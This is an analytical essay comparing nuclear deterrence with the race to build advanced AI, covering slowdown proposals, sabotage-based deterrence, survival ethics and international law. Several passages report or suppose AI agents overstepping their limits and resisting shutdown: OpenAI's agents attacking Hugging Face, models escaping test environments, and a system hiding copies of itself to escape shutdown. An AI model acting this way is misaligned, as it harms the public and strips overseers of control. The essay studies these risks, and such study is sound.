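A fair comparison must also include the wars that deterrence prevents. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, which would be about 240 million people today. If nuclear weapons prevented one war of that scale every fifty years, they would save nearly 5 million lives a year on average. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people, close to the worst case in the famine study by Xia and colleagues, would cancel that benefit if its yearly chance were about 0.1 per cent, so deterrence would save lives on balance only if the chance were lower. Any chance of extinction would lower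 that threshold.

Defenders of deterrence can fairly reply that abolition would not reduce the risk to zero. States could rebuild the weapons in a crisis, as Schell and the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto both acknowledge, and a rush to rebuild might be more dangerous than two nuclear forces that can each survive a first strike. It is therefore hard to say whether the world would be safer with or without nuclear weapons. There is decent evidence that fear restrains leaders, but very little that the remaining risk under deterrence is as low as 0.1 per cent a year.

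Deterrence theory also supports more restraint than its critics sometimes admit. By Jervis's reasoning, a state makes itself less safe when it builds weapons that could disarm a rival, because the rival then has a reason to strike first. A government that accepted this would still compete, but it would leave its rival able to retaliate.

### The argument for a careful leader

The usual case for competing in AI is that a lead gives a developer time to take precautions. A developer that is a year ahead can spend months on testing and still win. If it is behind, its caution protects no one when a careless rival finishes first. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a leader that knows its position can take more precautions the larger its lead. The fear that a rival would impose a permanent tyranny strengthens the case.

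In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid disaster, according to Semafor. By September he was more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI systems more capable, because AI systems were speeding up progress by helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

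His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

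Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also said that the United States would not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. In a sequel published on 30 November he still rejected a complete halt, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

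Amodei has a commercial interest, because a slowdown that preserved the current order would benefit a company near the front, like his. This is a reason to examine his premises carefully, though it doesn't make them false.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead on caution

A lead protects people only if the country that has it can slow down without losing it, and chooses to. Some evidence suggests that the United States could slow down and stay ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models, use methods that American companies have proved, and pick up ideas that leak out. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose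 about six months of material to learn from. Restricting the computing power that American companies use would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates come from one newsletter. ChinaTalk points out that delaying the release of finished models does not slow the growth of their capabilities. The company would still have the dangerous system in its own data centre. OpenAI's agents were in OpenAI's own data centre when they attacked Hugging Face. Of the two kinds of slowdown, delaying release therefore best preserves the lead but does the least to prevent loss of control during development.

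It is much less clear that the United States would choose caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 had already called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought the country could not risk losing its lead over China. Amodei's argument requires a leader willing to use the time that lead might provide for safety work, but on Trump's view the country should preserve the lead instead.

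The claim that the leading side is also the more careful one needs evidence too. The Hugging Face attack came from an American company, and Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's internet regulator has warned about advanced models escaping their test environments. These examples mean that a government can't show it is careful by pointing to its form of government, though they don't show that a Chinese lead would be safer.

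China also may not be trying to win the race the argument describes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that American companies have misrepresented China's priorities while using fear of China to argue for contracts and lighter regulation. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

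The Chinese response shows how a lead meant for safety looks to the country that is behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes to Xi Jinping the remark that Amodei's proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, protect American hegemony and shut China out of global governance.

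Even if the newspaper is wrong about Amodei's motives, a Chinese official would have reason to worry. Under the plan, China would have to accept limits while its rival stays ahead, with no assurance about what the rival would do with the advantage. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the *Straits Times*, Falcucci objects to phrases such as "grave danger" and "militarily existential" in an appeal for cooperation. He suggests starting from the vulnerability that both countries recognise, as the Cold War arms talks did.

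### If the prize is decisive, racing for it is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the racing argument and examine what else they imply. Those assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if the leading state's military capability grew too quickly for rivals to catch up and superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

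A rival that understood this would treat the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the contest is close and the first state might lose. They note that Amodei had earlier called for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", phrases that give China and Russia some reason for alarm.

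A state that avoided war would still have to control a system able to defeat the armies of superpowers. It would also have to prevent whoever ran the system from seizing power at home. Katzke and Futerman think such a takeover would probably end liberal democracy in the United States. For illustration, a state with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of these three dangers would have only about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

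The argument about war is the most persuasive because it follows fairly directly from what advocates of racing say the winner would gain. The argument about control is weaker. A system's power determines how much harm it could do if it disobeyed, but not how likely it is to disobey, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that likelihood. They also allow for an ordinary technological lead, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Amodei's case withstands their objections to the extent that a moderate lead is enough for his purposes.

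Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would give a country a decisive advantage. If AI improves in many small steps, being one step ahead may not let a country dominate its rivals. It might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. Rivals could prevent such a gap in several ways, such as copying the leader's methods, which costs less than discovering them, or stealing the finished model. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 could stop the most capable governments. A very fast burst of progress could still open a large gap, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the resulting AI.

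They summarise their case as payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters. The original figures represent the view of people who favour racing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The extra danger of a joint race lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing while the rival holds back from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the revised payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so the table alone doesn't defeat the case for racing.

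Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They support this claim by arguing that no race for AGI was yet under way in 2025. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so their judgment is not independent confirmation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

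People who favour racing have trouble answering both criticisms at once. The more decisive the advantage from winning, the more reason rivals have to attack, but the less decisive it is, the less a country loses by coming second. Supporters of racing can reply that nobody knows how decisive the advantage would be. This is only a partial answer, because a rival that fears a decisive advantage may act on that fear even if the advantage is imaginary.

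The same problem arises for nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that AI could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They reply that fear of a disarming strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also warn that governments losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. An automated system might not have shared Petrov's hunch that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

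### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to apply mutual vulnerability to AI. They argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence alone. If the builder lost control, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

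Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the AI company Scale AI. Two months earlier, Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War", Transformer reports. The paper advises the United States against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, but still recommends competing in chips, weapons and the economy.

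States would begin by spying on a project. They could then secretly sabotage it, for example by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be a late resort, followed by threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the builder could do little to protect itself. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal employees.

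They think this standoff already exists by default, but that governments have to maintain it. They say states should make clear in advance which acts would bring which response, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a chatbot. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty. The aim is to delay superintelligence while states work out how to verify what the others are doing.

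If the threat of attack works, any rival with the means can stop a project it considers too dangerous, so the most worried of these rivals sets the acceptable level of risk. This would narrow the gap between private and shared limits on risk without relying on goodwill. It also reverses the winner's curse, because the state most likely to attack is the one that most overestimates the danger.

### What rivals can see, and how they might respond

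Threatening sabotage makes sense only if governments can tell when a rival is getting close. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually reduce the need for huge data centres, which are the easiest targets to find. They therefore expect sabotage to slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently.

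Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about escalation. AI companies may become much better at stopping spies and hackers, partly by using AI to fix weaknesses in their software, which would leave a rival with only missiles to threaten them with. The rival might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced system was being trained there. They recall a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Deterrence would also require the two governments to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and each to believe that the other would really attack.

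Deterrence by sabotage also has no equivalent of the missile submarine, which made nuclear deterrence more stable by letting a state wait during an alarm and retaliate later if attacked. A state worried about a rival's superintelligence project has to act before the project succeeds, when its information is worst. Jervis thought fear was most likely to lead to war in this kind of situation, where waiting is dangerous.

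Katzke and Futerman make much the same prediction as Hendrycks and colleagues about how a frightened rival would behave, but they count that behaviour as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a reason nobody will race. Who is right depends on whether governments believe the threat soon enough to hold back. Some historical evidence suggests they would not. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments have sabotaged nuclear programmes, as with the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran, but in the best-known cases the victim had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat by China or the United States to bomb the other's data centres would be much harder to believe, although secret sabotage is easier to imagine.

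Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject sabotage outright. A race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say whether sabotage or a race would raise it more. They suggest that sabotage deserves most consideration if there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

### Whether threats can deter an AI system

MAIM threatens governments, so it could at most prevent them from building a dangerous system, not restrain the system itself. Gunitsky, a political scientist, doubts that nuclear theory can help with this problem. He argues that nuclear deterrence works because each state's cities and people serve as collateral, while an AI system that people can't control has no territory or population to lose.

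People can threaten to switch an AI system off, but Gunitsky replies that the threat works only if the system expects the punishment and cares about continuing to exist. It is unclear whether this is true of agents that can be copied to another server in moments. The Hugging Face attack gives Gunitsky's point some support, since Amodei describes the agents as sacrificing themselves for their group's success.

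A more capable system might well want to avoid shutdown, but that would not make it obedient. If it could plan well enough to understand the threat of shutdown, it could also look for ways to escape it, such as hiding copies of itself.

Gunitsky thinks the relationship between governments and their own armies is a better comparison. A civilian government gives soldiers the power to defeat its enemies, and the same power would let them overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones, divide commands and limit what units can tell one another. This makes the army less dangerous to the ruler but worse at fighting. Safety measures for AI can involve a similar tradeoff, because confining a system limits what it can do for its owner. A government that fears its rival more than its own AI will be tempted to loosen the confinement.

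## What may be sacrificed for survival, and who decides

A government that loosens its safety measures because it fears a rival is making a judgement about values as well as risks. It thinks preventing the rival's victory is worth some extra chance that nobody survives. People who argue for restraint usually assume instead that human survival matters more than anything states compete for, including freedom.

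### The dispute between Russell and Hook

Between April and July 1958, Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in the magazine *The New Leader* about what may be sacrificed for survival. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 77838* (2004) transcribes a handwritten note in which Russell described the question as whether "the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory".

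In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled that Hook thought human extinction would be better than Russian rule over the world. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that if people survive, it may be far better than the past. He pointed out that only a generation separated Genghis Khan, whose times he called horrible, from Kublai Khan, whose times he admired. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own preference for hope was not a logical argument.

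Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve it, as people had reformed or overthrown many past tyrannies. He thought the same was true of a Western victory, however bad communists thought it would be, whereas extinction would leave nobody to improve anything.

Russell also denied that a nuclear war could save freedom. He thought it might end the species or leave scattered bands of looters. The best possible result, in his view, was a harsh government rationing every necessity. The strategist Herman Kahn, who defended nuclear war in some circumstances, conceded that it would lead at best to "disaster socialism". Russell concluded that dying for a cause is noble only if the death helps the cause. Bernard Brodie, a founder of deterrence theory, came close to agreeing. *Thinking through and beyond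 survival in a nuclear age* (Considine, 2025) quotes his view that personal freedom would not survive a total nuclear war.

Hook denied that the West had to choose between war and surrender. In *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) restated his side of the debate and said he was convinced there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought communist leaders expected to win without a war and would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory. The editorial *Quick and the Dead* (1958) also denied that these were the only options, but it put more faith in diplomacy than in arms.

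Hook added that giving in would not guarantee survival. Once China had nuclear weapons, he warned, it might be less peaceful towards the Soviet Union than the West had been, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". This was a reasonable worry, since Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test.

He also accused his opponents of inconsistency. If the fear of a horrible death justifies surrender, he argued, those who died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected that sacrifice of them. But people who fought Hitler were not risking the end of humanity. Hannah Arendt drew this distinction when she said, as Worldview's *To the Summit-Reluctantly* reported in February 1958, that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race.

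Hook's charge is stronger against people who said that the Soviet Union had become milder since Stalin's death. Anyone who puts survival before everything has to accept that the West should give in even to a nuclear-armed Hitler rather than fight a nuclear war, so it makes no difference whether the tyrant is mild.

Russell was largely comparing two outcomes, while Hook was comparing two policies and disputing how likely each was to end in disaster. One can consistently agree with Russell that extinction is worse than tyranny and with Hook that surrender is a poor way to avoid extinction. No nuclear war occurred, as Hook expected, and the Soviet Union reformed and then dissolved, much as Russell thought tyrannies could.

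### When a risk to everyone might be worth running

People in this debate tend to confuse three views of survival. On the survival-first view, no amount of freedom justifies any addition to the risk of extinction. On the weighing view, survival matters enormously, but a government may run a small risk of extinction to protect freedom. On the third view, some futures would be as bad as extinction or worse.

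Suppose a government can surrender to a tyrannical rival, which would certainly prevent a war. Or it can resist, which will preserve its freedom unless the conflict ends in extinction, with a probability of p. Let free survival be worth 1, extinction 0, and survival under the rival t. Resisting is then worth 1 − p on average, and surrendering is worth t, so the government should resist if

p < 1 − t.

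| Value of survival under the rival (t) | Highest extinction risk worth running |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | Any risk short of certainty |

Someone with the survival-first view does not need the table, because they would surrender whenever resistance carried any risk of extinction. If surrender carried some risk too, they would only need to know which policy was safer. On the weighing view, the choice depends on the size of the risk. If t is 0.99, the government should resist when the risk is 0.5 per cent and surrender when it is 2 per cent.

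The survival-first view is simple, but it would require people to accept the worst tyranny imaginable to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. Very few people would agree to this. Schell's argument about infinite stakes has much the same flaw. The weighing view avoids this flaw but depends on two numbers that nobody knows.

The value of t depends mainly on how long the tyranny would last. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it and a year under tyranny is worth half as much as a free one. If the tyranny ends after a century, t is 0.995, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.5 per cent. If it never ends, t is 0.5, and the highest acceptable risk is 50 per cent. Russell's argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that tyrannies end. Counting future generations strengthens his case if that claim is true, but adds little otherwise.

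The value of p is no easier to settle. Russell observed that American bombers had taken off after birds, and once the moon, appeared on radar to be Soviet missiles. He wrote that an accidental war was unlikely in any given month but almost certain if the Cold War went on long enough. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within fifty years is about 39 per cent. If one such war in a hundred led to extinction, p would be about 0.4 per cent, just below the limit for a tyranny that lasted a century. The calculation leaves out the deaths in a war that humanity survived, which would weigh heavily against taking the risk.

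The same reasoning applies to an AI race, where a state that does not race may let a rival win. In the earlier example of two equal states, a joint pause holds when C is above about 2.33, which is equivalent to each state valuing a safe loss at more than 70 per cent of a win.

### Kavka's attempt to do without the numbers

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence in "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980). He considered a government that risks disaster whatever it does and has no reliable figures for the probabilities. If it can still tell which disaster is less likely, he argued, it should choose the policy that risks that one. He thought Soviet domination after unilateral American disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so he concluded that it was rational for the United States to keep its weapons.

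Kavka limited this rule to disasters of roughly similar size. Suppose disarming carries a 30 per cent chance of domination and deterrence a 2 per cent chance of extinction. If domination and extinction are about equally bad, deterrence is the better choice. But if t is 0.99, domination is only a hundredth as bad as extinction, and the 2 per cent risk of extinction is nearly seven times as bad as the 30 per cent risk of domination. Kavka's rule removes the need for exact probabilities, but one still has to judge how bad domination would be compared with extinction.

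In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), Kavka also argued that a leader might be right to form the intention to retaliate, because that could prevent a war, even though retaliating would be wrong. One difficulty is that armed forces train people and build machines to carry out the threat, so if deterrence fails, they may do so. If the enemy's attack has already filled the sky with soot, retaliation would add more and make it less likely that anyone survives, including the retaliating state's own people.

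### What happens when tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe

Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent world tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does. He proposed that people acting out of concern for humanity should maximise the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe. This answers Russell's argument, since Russell assumed that tyrannies end.

There is some reason to think a tyranny could last. Rulers have usually fallen because they died, their soldiers deserted them or foreign enemies defeated them. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan put a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand, though he made clear that this was a personal guess. He worried about technologies that might help such a government survive changes of leader. Automated surveillance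 and armies that never desert would also help it last.

A list of the worst outcomes can reasonably include tyranny, but including it weakens the claim that avoiding them is a good all states share. Everyone loses from extinction, but the rulers of a permanent tyranny are unlikely to think of their own victory as a catastrophe. Each side is therefore more likely to fear the other's victory than its own.

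Suppose two rival states agree that the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, and each sees a 4 per cent chance that the other will impose a permanent tyranny. Each can take a step that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction and takes two off the risk of the other's tyranny. By its own estimate, a state that takes this step alone cuts the total risk of existential catastrophe from 6 per cent to 5 per cent. But if both take it, their effects on the contest cancel out, so the risk of the other's tyranny stays at 4 per cent while the risk of extinction rises to 4 per cent. Each state then faces a total risk of 8 per cent, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma because each tried to protect humanity's future.

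The claim that survival is a shared good is therefore safest when it covers only extinction and other outcomes that both sides would recognise as terrible. Rivals may also share an interest in a world where nobody can impose permanent rule on the others, but a government that wants such a world has to give up any ambition to impose permanent rule itself.

A tyranny could conceivably be as bad as extinction, for example if it tortured everyone forever. But most people who lived under Stalin or Mao tried to stay alive, which is some evidence that they did not think death was better. Outsiders should be reluctant to decide otherwise for them.

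### Countries that bear the risk without a say

Arendt's remark raises a further problem, because the countries that would suffer from a great-power catastrophe do not all have the same freedom at stake. Russell asked what right opponents of communism had to kill innumerable people in India and Africa who wanted only to be left alone. He thought democracy would require their consent. In the earlier example, a country that would live equally well whichever side won has a t of 1, so no risk of extinction is worth taking for its sake.

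Nuclear tests and uranium mines have already damaged the health and land of particular communities, often colonised ones, while strategists discussed a future catastrophe. Considine criticises the habit of saying that nobody has used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki, given that states have tested more than 2,000 of them since 1945. In the Humanitarian Pledge, which came out of a 2014 Vienna conference, governments stated that national borders would not contain the effects of a nuclear explosion.

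Most countries have little influence over advanced AI either. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI found that, of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, 118 countries belonged to none and seven belonged to all. A country with no leading developer can regulate the AI products that companies sell to its people, but not the models that laboratories train abroad.

Defenders of deterrence can reply that neutral countries benefit too. If nuclear weapons have prevented another world war, they have saved many Indian and African lives. A victorious Soviet Union also might not have left neutral countries alone. Supporters of rapid AI development can point to medicines that would reach poor countries. These benefits could justify some risk, but the governments that impose the risk get most of the gains, so they are poor judges of whether it is worth taking for others.

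If every country had a veto, one government could block an action that made everyone else safer. It would be more practical to give exposed countries access to the evidence and a part in setting limits. Great powers might want this too. In the wars between India and Pakistan that Xia and colleagues modelled, the United States could lose most of its food without taking part in the fighting.

### Who defines the risk

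In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had shaped the study of existential risk. They thought the field relied on what they called a techno-utopian approach, which values the future largely for the huge numbers of people and advanced technologies it might contain. Most people have never endorsed this view, but it affects what counts as a catastrophe. Under it, a society that chose to remain small and technologically simple could count as a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

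Cremer and Kemp recommended separating the study of how humanity might go extinct from the ethical question of whether and why extinction would be bad. They also wanted a more diverse group of researchers and more democratic ways of making decisions about risk.

One could object that the public knows little about soot or machine learning, and that voters may ignore a danger until it is too late. This is a good objection to holding a referendum on the value of p. But specialists have no expertise in how much risk people would accept to avoid living under a rival, so it is a weak objection to asking the public that question. Democratic decisions also have limits. American voters could accept a risk that falls mostly on foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote.

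### Whether survival can settle an argument

Considine questions the premise that survival is the obvious goal. Supporters of deterrence and of disarmament both accept it and argue only about how to achieve survival, she writes, but nobody has settled what survival means or whose survival is at issue. Nuclear-armed states claim to protect survival by threatening to destroy everything. Their official doctrines also cover much more than staying alive. The United States and France refer to "vital interests", and Britain refers to its "way of life". In 1996, even the World Court declined to rule out using nuclear weapons when a state's own survival was at stake. Considine concludes that governments can use survival to justify anything, including a nuclear war.

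She draws on a 1987 study in which Carol Cohn found that American strategists used "survivability" mainly to describe missiles, submarines and bombers. A force that can survive an attack is supposed to protect people, as Brodie said, but planners could end up accepting vast numbers of deaths as long as enough weapons survived.

Much of this paradox comes from using "survival" for both the survival of a state and the survival of humanity. Humanity's survival is a shared good, but a state's is not, since its rivals might be pleased to see it disappear. If human survival ranked above that of any state, the doctrines Considine criticises would be unacceptable, because they put humanity at risk for the sake of a government or a way of life.

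Considine doesn't think that replacing the state with "humanity" solves the problem, because it suggests that everyone faces the same danger and has suffered the same harm. Everyone does face the same danger from extinction, but she has a good point about everything short of it. A policy that makes extinction less likely could still be unjust to the people who live near a test site.

She also cites Bill McSweeney, a security scholar, who accepts that people must be alive to do anything else but argues that this makes survival primary only in an uninteresting sense. Breathing is necessary for work, yet people take jobs that damage their lungs. Because every other good depends on survival, losing it would be extremely bad, but it does not follow that people should give up everything else to make survival slightly more likely. McSweeney's point therefore counts against the survival-first view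 but not against the weighing view.

### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry object to Sears's argument because powerful states could pursue their own interests in the name of humanity. They note that people who claimed to act for civilisation have often excluded others from it as savages, and that liberal states have justified wars as protecting human life. They also distinguish a threat, such as a missile ready for launch, which is close and has a direct cause, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that could make harm possible later. A biology student who might one day make a dangerous virus is part of a risk. If governments apply emergency measures to risks, it is hard to see where the measures would stop, since almost anyone's knowledge could eventually contribute to a disaster.

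They also worry about applying security thinking to the whole planet. Because that thinking developed around sovereign states, it could bring with it the assumption that someone must be sovereign over the planet. The result might be a "global security elite" working through existing inequalities between countries.

One way to judge a measure justified by human survival is to look at whom it restricts. A government gives up power when it limits its own companies' most dangerous AI projects and admits foreign inspectors, but it gains power when it denies advanced chips to other countries in humanity's name while its own companies carry on as before. The test is imperfect because the leading country can sometimes tolerate restrictions that would hurt a follower more, but it can still identify the most obvious abuses.

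Inaction also favours the powerful, because if no one can speak for humanity, the governments and companies that already control dangerous technologies will go on deciding how much risk everyone bears. Hobson and Corry don't claim that the dangers are imaginary, and they leave open how to reconcile concern for all human lives with a divided and unequal world.

### World government as remedy and danger

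If states can't protect their citizens from one another's weapons, one conclusion is that they should hand the weapons to a world government. *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), by the historian of international relations Campbell Craig, describes how the hydrogen bomb pushed the realist thinker Hans Morgenthau towards this idea, although Morgenthau had spent his career studying the struggle for power between states. Craig has also argued that deterrence between independent states is bound to fail eventually.

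At a constant yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a thousand years is about 0.7 per cent, which would support Craig's conclusion. But rivals could gradually reduce the risk without merging into one state, and his conclusion depends on the claim that they will not reduce it far enough.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom imagined a discovery that let almost anyone build a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would probably use one, and the police would have to catch them all in advance. He described a surveillance system for doing this, in which everybody wore a device that recorded what they did. A different discovery might reward whichever state attacked first, and preventing such an attack would require a world authority able to restrain governments. Bostrom argued that civilisation would almost certainly be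 devastated if such technologies arrived before the world had this kind of surveillance and authority.

Hobson and Corry treat this proposal as a warning of where uncritical security thinking can lead. Bostrom acknowledged that the same powers could support a tyranny, and his claim depended on discoveries that may never be made. But a surveillance system that could stop the first disaster would have to be in place beforehand, so its dangers would begin before any benefits, which might never come.

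Caplan estimated the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. Independent countries give people somewhere to flee and something better to compare their own government with, and they can defeat a tyrant from outside. If these guesses are right, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction a great deal to justify the added risk of lasting totalitarianism.

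Establishing an international authority could also be dangerous. Hook reminded readers that Russell had once wanted the United States to use its monopoly of atomic weapons to threaten the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s, Russell was prepared to risk a war to make the Soviet Union accept such an authority. A country that built a superintelligence it could control might be able to impose one alone, without anyone's consent.

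Supporters of a world authority can answer that it could control only nuclear weapons and the most dangerous AI systems, and leave taxes, schools and religion to national governments. But an authority strong enough to disarm a great power may be strong enough to take over those areas too, and a great power can ignore a weaker one.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, offers a way around this dilemma in *Bounding Power* (2007). He agrees that nuclear weapons make a world of unrestrained states too dangerous, but he thinks an unrestrained world state would be too dangerous as well, because nobody could check it either. He proposes that states bind one another through arms control and shared institutions, much as the branches of a constitutional government check each other, without creating a central army. This would protect states from a cheating member less well than a world government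 would, because no one could simply overpower the cheat. But states would be better able to resist if the wrong people took control of the institutions.

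## What international law says states owe to humanity's survival

States that want to restrain one another mostly use treaties and customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. No treaty sets out a general duty to protect human survival, and no international court has recognised one. But several narrower duties overlap with such a duty, and some lawyers think that together they already amount to one.

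### Which legal ideas cover risk

The principle of the "common heritage of mankind" is mainly about resources, so it is a poor fit for protecting human survival. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed it in 1967 for the deep seabed, and states adopted it in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. No country may claim the seabed beyond national limits, and an international authority manages its minerals for everyone's benefit. The margin of safety is also a commons, but it contains no resources to extract or share. Most of the acts that use it up take place inside states' own borders, where the principle doesn't apply.

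The term "common concern of humankind" refers to a problem rather than a place. States used it for climate change and the loss of biodiversity in two 1992 treaties. A government that accepts that climate change is a common concern can hardly claim that its emissions are a purely domestic matter. The idea could apply equally well to nuclear war or loss of control of AI, but it usually appears in preambles and does not specify what states must do.

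The duty to prevent harm across borders fits risk better because it requires action. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court later applied similar reasoning to pollution. A state must exercise due diligence, which means using all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

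Normally only an injured state can bring a claim. But in 1970 the Court held that states owe some obligations, such as those against genocide and slavery, to all other states. This would matter for survival, because no injured state would be left to bring a claim after an extinction. A state relying on this rule would still have to show that the obligation exists.

### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

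The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 comes fairly close to treating survival as a shared good. Its preamble refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind" and the need to make every effort to avert one. A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but does not itself impose duties.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested theirs before 1967, do not have to give them up at once. In return, every member promises under Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

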